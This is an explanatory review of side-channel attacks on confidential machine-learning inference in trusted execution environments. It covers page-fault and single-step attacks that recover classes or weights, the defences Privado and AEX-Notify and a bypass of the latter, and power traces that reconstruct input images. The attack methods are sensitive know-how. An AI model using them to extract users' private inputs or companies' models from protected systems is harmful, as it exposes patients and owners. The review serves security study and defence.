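# Recovering Private Inputs and Outputs from Secure AI Inference through Side Channels

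## What secure inference protects and what an observer can still measure

Secure inference means running a machine-learning model on private data, using someone else's computer, without letting the computer's owner read the data. For example, a hospital may want a cloud company's machines to check its X-rays for disease. The usual tool is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner and operating system.

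A TEE hides the numbers in a computation, but an observer can still measure how long the computation takes, how much power it draws and how it moves data in and out of memory, all of which can vary with the data. Each of these measurable by-products is called a side channel, and a recording of one during a single run of the program is called a trace. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used traces to recover the secret answer or part of the hidden input, usually by training a second model to translate traces into data.

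### One X-ray through an enclave

The best-studied TEE is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects one program at a time inside a memory region called an enclave. *Intel SGX Explained*, a technical analysis of the design by Costan and Devadas, uses the processing of confidential medical images as its example application. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) describes a full service of this sort. A company has trained a network that finds diseases in radiology images and wants to sell its use to hospitals, but it has no data centre, so it runs the network on a rented machine. The company wants to keep the network's parameters secret, the hospitals want to keep their images secret, and neither trusts the host, which is the rented machine with its operating system and administrators.

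The host's software loads the program into the enclave, so the host knows the enclave's exact initial contents. The program therefore cannot contain any secrets when it is loaded. During loading, the processor computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.

The hospital then uses attestation to check what it is talking to. It picks a secret number A and sends g^A, from which nobody can feasibly compute A. The enclave picks its own secret B and replies with g^B and a signature over g^A, g^B and the hash. The signing key belongs to the processor and is certified by the manufacturer. If the hash matches the program the hospital expects, the hospital and the enclave both compute the same key, g^(AB). The host relayed every message but cannot compute this key, and it cannot substitute a key of its own because the signature covers both g^A and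 g^B. The company follows the same procedure to deliver its parameters.

The hospital now encrypts the X-ray with the shared key and uploads it. The enclave decrypts it, runs the network, encrypts the diagnosis with the same key and sends it back. Each hospital has a separate key, so one customer cannot read another's images, and the company that owns the network sees neither images nor diagnoses.

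| Stage | What the host can see | What the host cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | The program and the network's architecture | Nothing is secret yet |
| Attestation and key exchange | g^A, g^B and the signed hash | The shared key |
| Upload | The encrypted image, its size and its time of arrival | The image |
| Computation | Running time, and which regions of memory the enclave uses | The image, the parameters and all intermediate results |
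| Reply | The encrypted reply, its size and its time of departure | The diagnosis |

Most of the problems are in the fourth row. Ordinary processor instructions work on plain numbers, so the enclave has to decrypt the image before processing it. The plain values exist only on the processor chip, in its registers and caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). The processor encrypts the values when they move to main memory, but it does not hide the addresses they go to, as Kisand and Randmets (2025) point out in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*. A side-channel attacker measures the work the processor does on the decrypted data instead of trying to break the encryption.

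Attestation does not protect against side-channel leaks. A matching hash proves only which program is running, so a program that leaks can still pass the check.

Other attacks on secure inference use no measurements. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), for example, assumes a perfect TEE without side channels and exploits a mathematical flaw in the surrounding protocol, recovering secrets by solving a system of linear equations. Protocol flaws like this one and side-channel leakage need separate fixes.

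Intel's threat model for SGX, the list of attacks the design is meant to withstand, excludes power analysis and other side channels. Costan and Devadas found that SGX had rather thorough guarantees against straightforward software attacks but almost non-existent ones against side channels, and concluded that a careful developer could not rely on it for side-channel protection. *EnclaveX* (2026), a more recent system for confidential AI on protected processors and graphics chips, also puts side channels out of scope, even though it assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and can probe the memory. The platform it runs on does include defences against some cache attacks.

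Many newer systems, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual computer with its own operating system inside the TEE. Developers can move existing software into it with few changes, and attestation works in much the same way, but the user has to trust much more code. Kisand and Randmets consider most of the attack routes against SGX still relevant to TDX. Memory encryption also changed. On older SGX processors, an outsider could not tell whether two writes to the same address stored the same value. SEV-SNP's encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can see whether an encrypted memory block has changed. This leak is called the ciphertext side channel.

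### Where a neural network can leak

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input h, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W, adds constants b called biases, and applies an activation function a to each entry of the result. The layer's output is therefore a(Wh + b), and each entry of it is the output of one neuron. Training sets the weights and biases, and inference leaves them fixed.

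The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron whose weighted sum is 2.3 outputs 2.3, while one whose weighted sum is −1.1 outputs zero and is inactive for that input. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each output class, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. A language model's output layer works the same way, with tokens as its classes, which are the words or pieces of words it can write next.

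Most of this arithmetic reveals little through the memory addresses it uses. Grover and colleagues note that matrix multiplication, which makes up over 90% of the computation in many networks, performs the same operations whatever the numbers are. But common software libraries have implemented ReLU with a conditional branch, an "if" statement that sends the processor down different routes for positive and negative numbers, and the two routes touch different memory addresses. Inputs from the same class tend to activate similar sets of neurons, especially in the last layers, so the record of which way each branch went contains information about the diagnosis. Max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, has the same weakness.

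ReLU is one example of a general problem. According to Kisand and Randmets, code can leak a secret when its branches, loop lengths or memory addresses depend on that secret, or when it uses instructions, such as division, whose duration varies with their operands. These leaks depend on how a function is implemented, and a programmer can compute ReLU, max(0, z), without any branch. Code is data-oblivious if its branches and memory addresses do not depend on secret data.

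Writing such code is hard because the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may put a branch back. In an example from Kisand and Randmets, a routine for choosing between two whole numbers compiled safely, but gained a conditional jump when a second routine used it to choose between two fractional numbers.

### Computing without decrypting

Fully homomorphic encryption is one way to avoid decrypting data on the server. The hospital sends an encrypted image, the server does arithmetic directly on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can decrypt the result. The privacy comes from the mathematics of the encryption, so nobody needs to trust the server's hardware or software.

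*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that CKKS, the encryption scheme it uses, offers three operations on encrypted lists of numbers: addition, multiplication and rotation. CKKS cannot compute a ReLU, since that would require finding out whether an encrypted number is positive. Developers have to replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it, which also removes the branch that leaks information in an enclave.

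Running a language model on encrypted data takes a lot of memory and time. Llama3-8B, which is small by current standards at eight billion parameters, needs 112 terabytes of memory in encrypted form before compression. Cerium, running on several graphics chips, takes 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first token of a reply. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes about six minutes on a single Nvidia H100 chip with an input of 128 tokens, 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, which needed 1,651.9 seconds. These times are impressive for the field, but still much too long for people to put up with in a chatbot.

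In secure multi-party computation, the hospital instead splits the image into shares that each look random and gives each share to a different computer. The computers compute the answer together by exchanging messages, and none of them holds the image. The protection depends on the computers not pooling their shares, and exchanging the messages takes time.

Both techniques prevent any single server from handling the plain image, which removes most of what a side-channel attacker would measure there. But Jayashankar and colleagues exclude the size of the input, the number of generated tokens and the identity of the model from their guarantee, because an observer can infer these from the shape of the computation. Enclaves remain attractive mainly because they run ordinary code at close to normal speed.

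### Two meanings of "model inversion"

Papers on recovering data from traces often call their method model inversion, a term that first meant something else.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced it in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose depends partly on the patient's genes. They took a published type of model that predicts the dose y from a patient's features x₁, …, x_d, and asked whether someone who knew the dose and the other features could work backwards to the genetic marker x₁. Their algorithm tries every possible value v of the marker, runs the model forwards, and keeps the value that maximises

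err(y, f(v, x₂, …, x_d)) · p₁(v) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d).

The term err is large when the model's prediction is close to the patient's real dose. Each p is the frequency of a feature value in the population. The attack predicted one marker correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for guessing without the model. A model trained directly on the original data to predict the marker did only about five percentage points better than the attack.

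An attacker can try every value of a gene with three variants, but not every possible photograph with 10,304 pixels. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart avoided this exhaustive search in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* by using the confidence scores that many face-recognition services returned along with a name. They started from an image and changed it step by step to raise the score for a chosen name. This produced a blurred but recognisable face of a person in the training data. For the simplest of the three networks they attacked, skilled viewers picked the right person out of a line-up close to 95% of the time, and viewers overall did so more than 80% of the time. The attack worked less well on the other two networks, but the results were still well above chance.

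In the original sense of model inversion, the attacker looks at a model's outputs, and the private data usually belongs to the people whose records trained it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives this as the standard definition. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, by He, Zhang and Lee, moved the target from training data to the data a user submits for inference, in systems where several parties each run part of the network. Side-channel attacks also target the user's data, but the attacker may see no output at all and instead tries to invert the mapping from the secret input to the side-channel trace.

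Reading answers through a side channel is easy to confuse with model inversion. Grover and colleagues demonstrate an attack that recovers answers from memory traces, yet the same paper lists model inversion, as Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described it in 2015, as out of scope. The assumed attacker is also different. The 2015 paper excluded malicious service providers and considered malicious customers, whereas enclaves exist because users do not trust the provider.

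### How an attacker learns to read a trace

Let x be the secret input, y = f(x) the answer of the target model (the protected model under attack), and t the trace. Roughly, t = s(x) + noise, where s stands for everything the program and hardware do to turn an input into a measurement. Nobody can write s down for a modern processor, so the attacker estimates the inverse of s from examples, in two phases.

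The first is profiling. The attacker chooses inputs x₁, …, x_N, has the target model process them, and records the traces t₁, …, t_N. The attacker then trains a recovery model g on these pairs, adjusting it until the total error

ℓ(g(t₁), x₁) + … + ℓ(g(t_N), x_N)

is as small as possible. For images, ℓ might be the average squared difference between pixels. In the second phase the attacker records a single trace t* while the target model works on a victim's input, and computes g(t*), an estimate of that input.

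To recover the output instead of the input, the attacker trains on pairs (tᵢ, yᵢ) and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. This is usually easier, since y may be one of ten classes while x consists of thousands of pixels. It can be just as harmful, because an attacker who learns that the network's output was "tumour" has little need for the scan.

In Grover and colleagues' attack, an attacker inside the cloud company also signs up as an ordinary customer, which gives them their own key and a legitimate channel to the enclave. They submit their own images (up to 10,000 in the experiments), decrypt the answers, and record the memory trace of each run from the host's side. They reduce each trace to a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each ReLU decision in the last layers, and train a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict the answers from these lists.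 The attacker doesn't need the weights or need to know which neuron corresponds to which address, but they do need access to the target model (or a close copy on similar hardware) and have to pay for the queries.

A recovery model can extract only the information a trace contains. Kisand and Randmets point out that many sorting programs access memory in the same pattern for the list 3, 1, 2 as for the list 10000, 9, 370, because only the order of the numbers affects what the program does. An attacker with a perfect trace therefore learns the order of the numbers but nothing about their sizes. When several inputs fit the same trace, a trained model tends to return whatever was typical of its training data.

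Results therefore need to be compared with a prior-only baseline, which is the score a recovery model reaches when it ignores the trace and guesses from typical data. With ten equally common classes, this baseline is 10%. The 36% in the warfarin study is the same kind of baseline. The comparison matters even more for reconstructed images. Chest X-rays, for example, look much alike, so a model could produce a convincing one without having learned anything about the patient.

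### Who can observe, and what they can record

The host can observe the most. Its operating system allocates the enclave's memory in 4-kilobyte pages and can learn which page the program is using at each moment. Kisand and Randmets advise developers to assume that the host sees every memory read and write, because research tools can interrupt an enclave after every instruction and take a measurement. Intel has since added a feature that makes this much harder on SGX servers. TDX came with built-in protection, but its first implementation had a flaw. Very close observation also slows the program down. One attack partially recovered images from a JPEG decoder inside an enclave, but it lengthened a run from 62 milliseconds to 219 seconds, which a waiting user might well notice.

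A co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same machine. Co-tenants do not control the operating system and cannot pause the victim's program. But if the two programs share caches, a co-tenant can time its own memory accesses to work out which locations the victim's program has used. The exposure is greatest when both programs run on one processor core at the same time, which Intel calls hyper-threading and a provider can switch off.

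An observer with a probe can measure the current that the hardware draws or the electromagnetic field around it. Power consumption depends in part on how many ones there are in the binary numbers that an instruction handles, so a power trace can vary with the data even in data-oblivious code, where the sequence of instructions never changes. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models in phones and other small devices, finds that successful physical attacks typically require access to the device, a program on it, or a position nearby. These are much harder to get in a guarded data centre than for a camera on a lamp post. Software can sometimes measure power too. Intel's processors used to report their power use to software in such detail that the company had to restrict the readings to protect SGX.

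A network eavesdropper sees only encrypted packets passing between the user and the service, but can still measure their sizes and, less precisely, their timing, regardless of what happens inside the processor.

In *FeatureBleed* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary remote user who times the replies to their own queries. Before answering, the service looks up a sensitive fact about a person in a database, such as their watchlist status, and adds it to the model's input. The attacker, who knows the rest of the input, combines it with the answer and the response time to infer the hidden fact. This setting is nearly the same as the warfarin study's, except that the attacker also uses the response time.

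## 2015 to 2018: page faults reveal the class of an encrypted image

The operating system gives an enclave its pages of memory and can also take them away. If the program in the enclave then needs a missing page, the processor pauses the program and calls the operating system, an event known as a page fault. The operating system restores the page and lets the program continue, but a malicious operating system first records which page it was.

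### Reading a novel from page faults

In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado turned this routine into a side channel. They called it a controlled channel because the attacker decides when the faults happen. Most side-channel attackers have to average measurements over many runs of a program because interrupts and other software add noise. Page faults don't have this noise, so a single run was enough.

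Xu and colleagues' simplest example is a program with one function that greets men and another that greets women. If the two functions are on different pages and the operating system has made both pages inaccessible, the next page fault reveals the user's sex. In real programs, many functions share a page, and SGX gives the operating system only the page number, not the position within the page. They therefore used the order of the faults. The two or three pages that a program used just before reaching a function were usually enough to identify that function.

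Xu and colleagues attacked three widely used libraries, including FreeType, which draws letters on a screen. Each character has different curves and takes a different path through the code, and they found a small set of pages on which the number of faults was different for every character. They had FreeType draw all 39,719 words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and recovered an exact copy in each of ten attempts.

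Hunspell, a spell checker, looks words up in a table spread over many pages. It touches the same pages in the same order when it first stores a word and when it later looks the word up, so an attacker who watches the dictionary load can recognise the words afterwards. On one of the two systems tested, the page faults alone identified about 64% of the book's words. Most of the other words shared their pages with a few more dictionary words, and a statistical model of English raised the figure to 89% by picking the most likely candidate.

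The third library, libjpeg, unpacks compressed photographs in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. When a row or column of a block has no variation, libjpeg takes a shortcut that accesses memory less often. The number of page faults therefore measures how much detail a block contains. Xu and colleagues drew one pixel per block from these counts and got something like an outline of the photograph. The quality varied over their 18 test images, but the main features were usually easy to make out.

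Xu and colleagues did this without a trained recovery model. They read the libraries' source code, worked out by hand which page faults depended on the secret, and looked up the secret that matched the faults they observed. They ran the attacks on prototypes of two protection systems, Haven and InkTag, and had no SGX hardware to measure the slowdown on. On the Haven prototype, the attack on FreeType lengthened a run from 5.2 to 19.3 seconds.

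### Why neural networks looked safer

Font engines and spell checkers have many branches and table lookups that depend on the data. A neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, so Grover and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that this kind of attack would work on one. Page faults also seemed to give little detail. *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) describes them as noise-free but coarse, and suggests that page-level records were too coarse to be Intel's main concern.

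As a precaution, Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, rewrote several machine-learning algorithms by hand so that the data would not affect which memory addresses they accessed. But nobody had shown that an ordinary neural network in an enclave leaked its answers until Grover and colleagues did so in 2018.

### One bit from each neuron

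Grover and colleagues attacked two small image classifiers. One was a four-layer network that recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 99% accuracy. The other was a version of the LeNet design that sorted colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as "airplane" and "horse", with 79% accuracy. Both used ReLU after every hidden layer.

In the Torch library, ReLU has a branch that overwrites a neuron's weighted sum, and the program executes it only if the sum is zero or less. The operating system can detect this through page faults by leaving the enclave a single page of memory, so that every move to another page causes a fault. The attacker compares the traces from different inputs, finds where they diverge, and records a 1 where the program executed the branch and a 0 where it skipped it. ReLU runs in a loop over the neurons, so the result is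 a list with one bit per neuron.

Using only the last one or two ReLU layers keeps the recovery model small. The bits record which neurons were active but not how strongly.

Suppose the last ReLU layer has four neurons, and the trace of a victim's image gives the bits (1, 0, 1, 0). From the profiling runs, the attacker's logistic regression has learned the weights (2, −1, 1.5, −2) and the bias −0.5 for the class "horse". The score for "horse" is

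2·1 + (−1)·0 + 1.5·1 + (−2)·0 − 0.5 = 3.

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score z = 3 into a probability of about 0.95. The opposite trace, (0, 1, 0, 1), has a score of −3.5, which gives a probability of about 0.03. With ten classes, the attacker computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest score. A real layer has many more neurons, but the calculation is the same.

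When the attacker profiled with 10,000 inputs, the recovery model predicted the correct class for 97% of MNIST images and 71% of CIFAR-10 images. Guessing from class frequencies alone would be correct about 10% of the time. Far fewer profiling inputs were enough for MNIST's handwritten digits, but accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs kept rising as the attacker added more.

Grover and colleagues point out that the attack's accuracies of 97% and 71% come close to the target models' own 99% and 79%. The comparison is loose, because a target model's accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly, whereas the attacker trains on the model's answers, right or wrong. An attacker who predicted every answer would score 100% against those answers, even if the model was often mistaken. The attack's accuracies are still alarming for a method as simple as logistic regression.

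More seriously, both figures assume the attacker sees the complete memory trace, with the full address of every access, which Grover and colleagues call the worst case. They explain how page faults or cache measurements could supply the same bits, but give no separate accuracy for an attacker limited to either. They also assume that the network runs its steps one after another, which lets the attacker tell which bits belong to the last layers.

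The attack recovers the secret output, which is the image's class, but not the image itself. One of ten classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, while an MNIST image in Torch's format has 1,024 pixels. Many different photographs of horses also produce the same class.

### Replacing branches with conditional moves

The same paper's fix uses the conditional move, an instruction that Intel-compatible processors have had for decades. It copies a value from one register to another only if a condition holds. For ReLU, the repaired program loads the neuron's sum and zero into registers, compares them, performs the conditional move and writes the result back to memory. It executes the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whether the sum is positive or negative. The host cannot read the registers, so the trace no longer reveals whether the sum was positive.

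Grover and colleagues automated this change with a tool called Privado. They had noticed that nearly all the risky branches in neural-network code either assign a value to a variable or do nothing. In Torch, 15 of the 18 activation functions fit this description, as do all three max-pooling functions and the final step that picks the class with the highest probability. Privado searches the library's source code for branches that depend on the input or the weights and replaces each one. To check the result, Grover and colleagues recorded every instruction and memory address for all the inputs in their test data and found no differences between the traces.

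The reported overhead averages 17.18% across 11 networks. This figure compares the repaired network inside an enclave with an ordinary network outside one, so it includes the slowdown from SGX itself. Individual results range from 27.4% faster to 90.4% slower. Most of the slowdown came from swapping memory pages in and out when a network was too large for the test machine's roughly 90 megabytes of protected memory. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, took 0.99 seconds outside the enclave, 1.88 seconds inside it, and 1.885 seconds inside it after the repair. Removing the branches added only about 1% on average.

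Data-oblivious code adds this little overhead only because neural networks have so few branches to remove. *EnclaveTree* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) cites a general-purpose system that hides the memory accesses of any program but makes it about 51 times slower. The paper deals with decision trees, which are a harder case than neural networks. A decision tree classifies a patient through a series of tests, and the result of each test determines which part of memory the program reads next. *EnclaveTree* hides this path by rewriting the whole tree as a matrix multiplication. With a tree nine levels deep, this was 6.5 to 9.2 times faster, depending on the number of features, than the obvious method of scanning every node at each level.

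Grover and colleagues did not design Privado to prevent leaks through running time, and they treated the network's architecture as public. Their search for branches can miss some, such as those in hand-written machine code, and they compared traces for only a limited set of networks and images. Conditional moves also do not stop the ciphertext side channel, because the repaired ReLU writes every result back to memory, even when the value has not changed.

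### Sigmoid and the maths library

The paper also contains an error that went unnoticed for several years. Grover and colleagues classed two older activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, as safe without any repair. Sigmoid is the logistic function from the example above, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and tanh is closely related. They reasoned that neither formula contains a condition. But a processor has no built-in operation for e^x in ordinary code, so the code calls a maths library routine, which may contain many conditional branches.

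*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) examined the routine that Intel supplies for computing e^x in SGX enclaves. The routine has 11 different ways of returning an answer. For example, if x is above about 88.72, e^x is too large for a 32-bit number and the routine stops after 17 instructions, while ordinary values take more. Someone who can count the instructions can therefore tell which range x fell into.

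Spielman and colleagues used this to steal a network's weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies the input by a hidden weight w and passes the result to the routine. The attacker submits different inputs and homes in on the one where the routine just tips over into the "too large" case. If that input is 3.2164, then w must be 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. A real neuron has several weights and a bias, and each tipping point gives only one equation:

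w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 88.72168.

A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker finds 12 tipping points, using more than one of the routine's thresholds, and solves the equations together.

Spielman and colleagues mainly targeted a network that predicts insurance costs, running inside an SGX enclave with a small version of Google's TensorFlow library. Its first layer had 100 neurons, which used e^x as their activation function, and 1,200 weights and biases, all of which they recovered. After 20 search steps per weight or bias, the average error was below 1%, although the largest error was about 560 times the average. By their formula, that takes 1,200 × 20 = 24,000 runs of the network, and a full search of 55 steps takes 66,000. Limiting or monitoring queries would make the attack much harder.

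A second, smaller network used sigmoid. TensorFlow's sigmoid code has branches in addition to those in the maths library. It returns exactly 1 if the neuron's sum is above about 16.6, and switches to a simpler formula below −9. Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer of this network too, so Privado's claim about sigmoid is true of the formula but false of this implementation. The attacker could not determine the signs of the second layer's weights, because sigmoid's outputs always lie between 0 and 1, which gave the attacker less control over the values that reached that layer.

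Spielman and colleagues then checked how common such code was.

| Library and build | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, optimisation off | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, default settings | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite outside SGX | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
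| TensorFlow on an ordinary processor | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not applicable | Leaks | Safe with vector instructions |

"Safe" here means only that the memory accesses do not depend on the data. The pattern is nearly the reverse of what Grover and colleagues described. ReLU, the leak they exploited, is branch-free in every build except the one with optimisation off, while sigmoid leaks in four of the six. The compiler removed ReLU's branch only to make the code faster, and a different setting brings it back. Whether PyTorch's softmax leaks depends on which version the library chooses after checking which instructions the processor supports. Inside an enclave, the untrusted host usually supplies that information and could misreport it to trigger the leaky version.

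The attacker in this study had to choose the inputs, and stole the company's weights rather than a customer's data. The leak should concern customers too, because each call to the routine for e^x shows the host which range a neuron's sum fell into, much as the ReLU branch showed its sign. Spielman and colleagues did not test how well those ranges would predict a diagnosis.

### Interrupting an enclave after every instruction

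Page faults alone could not have supplied the instruction counts, because once a program has access to a page, it can run a loop there thousands of times without causing another fault. *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* (Hähnel, Cui and Peinado, 2017) presented two new, finer-grained side channels for an attacker who controls the operating system. In the same year, a research group released SGX-Step, the tool that Spielman and colleagues later used.

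SGX-Step exploits the timer that an operating system normally uses to share a processor between programs. The attacker sets the timer to go off almost as soon as the enclave resumes, so the enclave completes one instruction before stopping again. This technique is called single-stepping. After each step, the attacker uses the operating system to check which pages the enclave used. The attacker still sees only page numbers, but now learns exactly how many instructions the program ran on each page, and in what order. This is precise enough to distinguish two branches when one is a single instruction longer than the other.

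*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) added a measurement of how long each step takes. A single time reveals very little, since most instructions finish within a few processor cycles and the measurements are noisy, but a long series can identify the code. Park and colleagues generated 300 random networks, recorded each one ten times inside an enclave, and trained a neural network to recognise from these times which function was running. A second, statistical model then followed the program through the smaller blocks within each function and counted loop iterations. These counts often equal a property of the network in the enclave, such as the number of filters in a layer.

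This attack recovers the target model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, but not its inputs, outputs or weights. Park and colleagues tested it on 100 new random networks for each of three software libraries and correctly identified 97.3%, 96.4% and 93.6% of the architectural details. Other attacks, including Privado's and the theft of weights through e^x, assume the architecture is known, so this attack can supply it. Park and colleagues also used a recovered architecture to make images intended to fool the target model. On LeNet, 57.8% of these images succeeded, compared with 34% of images made with the best of four standard architectures.

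Park and colleagues argue that removing secret-dependent branches would do little against their attack, because it relies on the pattern of times over many instructions. This is true for recovering the architecture, but not for recovering a user's data. Data-oblivious code runs the same sequence of instructions for every input, so recognising the sequence identifies the network but reveals nothing about the X-ray. Differences in the duration of individual instructions could still leak information about the input, and the timing attacks of 2019 to 2022 use these differences. Park and colleagues also averaged 50 recordings of each target network to remove noise, whereas a host gets only one recording of a patient's scan if it goes through the enclave once.

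### Making enclaves aware of interruptions

Early defences tried to detect single-stepping from inside the enclave, for example by counting its interruptions. They slowed programs down, and they sometimes raised false alarms because every computer also has harmless interruptions.

Intel responded with a feature that now makes single-stepping harder on SGX servers. Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, in *AEX-Notify* (2023), designed it to combine new hardware and software. After each interruption, the enclave first runs a short trusted routine that fetches the pages the program is about to use. SGX-Step needs the next instruction to be slow enough for the timer interrupt to arrive while it is running. Fetching the pages beforehand makes that instruction faster, so the attacker can no longer be sure of stopping the program after exactly one instruction. Piessens (2023), one of the designers,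 described the defence in a talk as "principled but probabilistic".

It does not prevent page-fault attacks, as Spielman and colleagues point out, so the channel from 2015 stays open. Developers also have to switch it on. Park and colleagues recommend it, but found that most popular frameworks for building enclaves, other than Intel's development kit, did not support it. Researchers have demonstrated single-stepping on AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX as well as on SGX.

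*AEX-NStep* (2025) shows that the AEX-Notify defence can fail even when developers have enabled it. The attacker counts interruptions instead of stopping the enclave after every instruction. A longer branch is interrupted more often on average, and repeated runs make the difference clear. A second version controls the timing of the interruptions well enough to tell the branches apart in a single run. It recovered secret keys from digital-signature code running in enclaves with AEX-Notify enabled. The paper concludes that AEX-Notify is unsuitable for machines with hyper-threading switched on.

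## 2018 to 2022: power and electromagnetic traces recover pixels

A chip's power consumption varies with the data it processes, even when the code is data-oblivious. Starting in 2018, researchers used this variation to recover the pixels of input images, whereas Grover and colleagues' attack on enclaves had recovered only an image's class. Nearly all of this work was on chips without a TEE. The best-known power attack on enclaves recovered cryptographic keys, not images.

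### Why power depends on data

A chip represents each bit by a high or a low voltage. To change a bit it has to switch transistors, which charges or discharges a small stretch of wire and draws current. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the usual formula for this part of a chip's power consumption:

P = α · C · V² · f.

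C is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. These stay roughly the same whatever data the program processes. The remaining factor, α, is the fraction of transistors that switch in a clock cycle, and it depends on the data.

Attackers can't observe individual transistors, so they approximate α by counting bits. The Hamming distance between two binary numbers is the number of positions in which they differ, and attackers use it to estimate how many bits flip when one number replaces the other. The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its bits are 1, so 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. If a register held zero beforehand, the Hamming weight of the new number equals the number of bits that flip.

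A greyscale pixel is usually one byte, with 256 possible values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose an attacker learns that a pixel has a Hamming weight of 4. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight bits are 1, so 70 values remain possible. If all 256 values were equally likely at first, narrowing them to n gives the attacker log₂(256/n) bits of information.

| Hamming weight of the pixel | Values that remain possible | Information gained |
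|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | 8 bits |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | 5 bits |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | 3.2 bits |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | 2.2 bits |
| 4 | 70 | 1.9 bits |

Middle weights are the most common, so on average the Hamming weight of a random byte reveals about 2.5 of its 8 bits. Measurement noise reduces this further. The weight is also a poor guide to brightness. The greys 127 and 128 look identical, but 127 has a Hamming weight of 7 and 128 has a weight of 1. To find a pixel's value, an attacker has to combine several readings from calculations that involve it.

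### An image from an accelerator's power supply

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) were the first to recover input images from the power traces of a neural-network accelerator, a chip built to run networks quickly. They built their accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire. It had no TEE, and its board was designed for power measurements. They assumed the attacker was an insider at the company that designed or hosted the accelerator, and knew the network's architecture and the image size but not the weights.

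They targeted the network's first layer because it works directly on the image. This layer slides a small table of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights and adds the results. The accelerator handled one position per clock cycle, so the power used in each cycle depended on only a few pixels. In simulations, the circuit doing these multiplications used more than 80% of the power.

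An oscilloscope recorded the supply voltage every 0.4 nanoseconds. The wiring spread the power signal from each clock cycle into later cycles, much as a capacitor charges and discharges gradually. Wei and colleagues fitted a charging curve to each cycle, estimated how far its tail extended into later cycles, and subtracted the tail from them.

The simpler attack needs no profiling. When the kernel moves across a plain background, the pixels under it hardly change from one cycle to the next, so only a few transistors switch and power consumption stays low. The attacker sets a power threshold and marks every position below it as background, which produces a black-and-white silhouette of whatever is in the picture.

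Wei and colleagues tested this on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. They scored the silhouettes with a separate classifier that recognised 99.2% of ordinary digits. It recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes when the accelerator used 3-by-3 kernels and 64.6% with 5-by-5 kernels. Guessing without any trace would be right about 10% of the time. A larger kernel overlaps the digit at more positions, so the recovered strokes are thicker, and a thick 1 can look like an 8.

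The paper also reports that the attack labelled 86.2% of pixels correctly as background or digit. Guessing "background" everywhere would score around 80%, because about four fifths of the pixels in MNIST are black, so the recognition rate is better evidence that the attack works.

The stronger attack recovers shades of grey but needs profiling. As a 3-by-3 kernel moves one step sideways, 12 pixels affect the power. At one byte per pixel, they have 256¹² possible combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is too many to try. But the network applies many kernels to the same image in turn, and each produces a different power reading for the same 12 pixels. Wei and colleagues used nine kernels, so each patch of the image had a signature of nine numbers.

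During profiling, the attacker runs known images through the accelerator and stores each patch with its signature in a table called a power template, which serves as the recovery model. Given a victim's trace, the attacker looks up stored patches with similar signatures. This left about 1,600 candidates per position. Because neighbouring patches overlap, the attacker then chooses candidates that agree on the pixels they share and averages the values where small differences remain.

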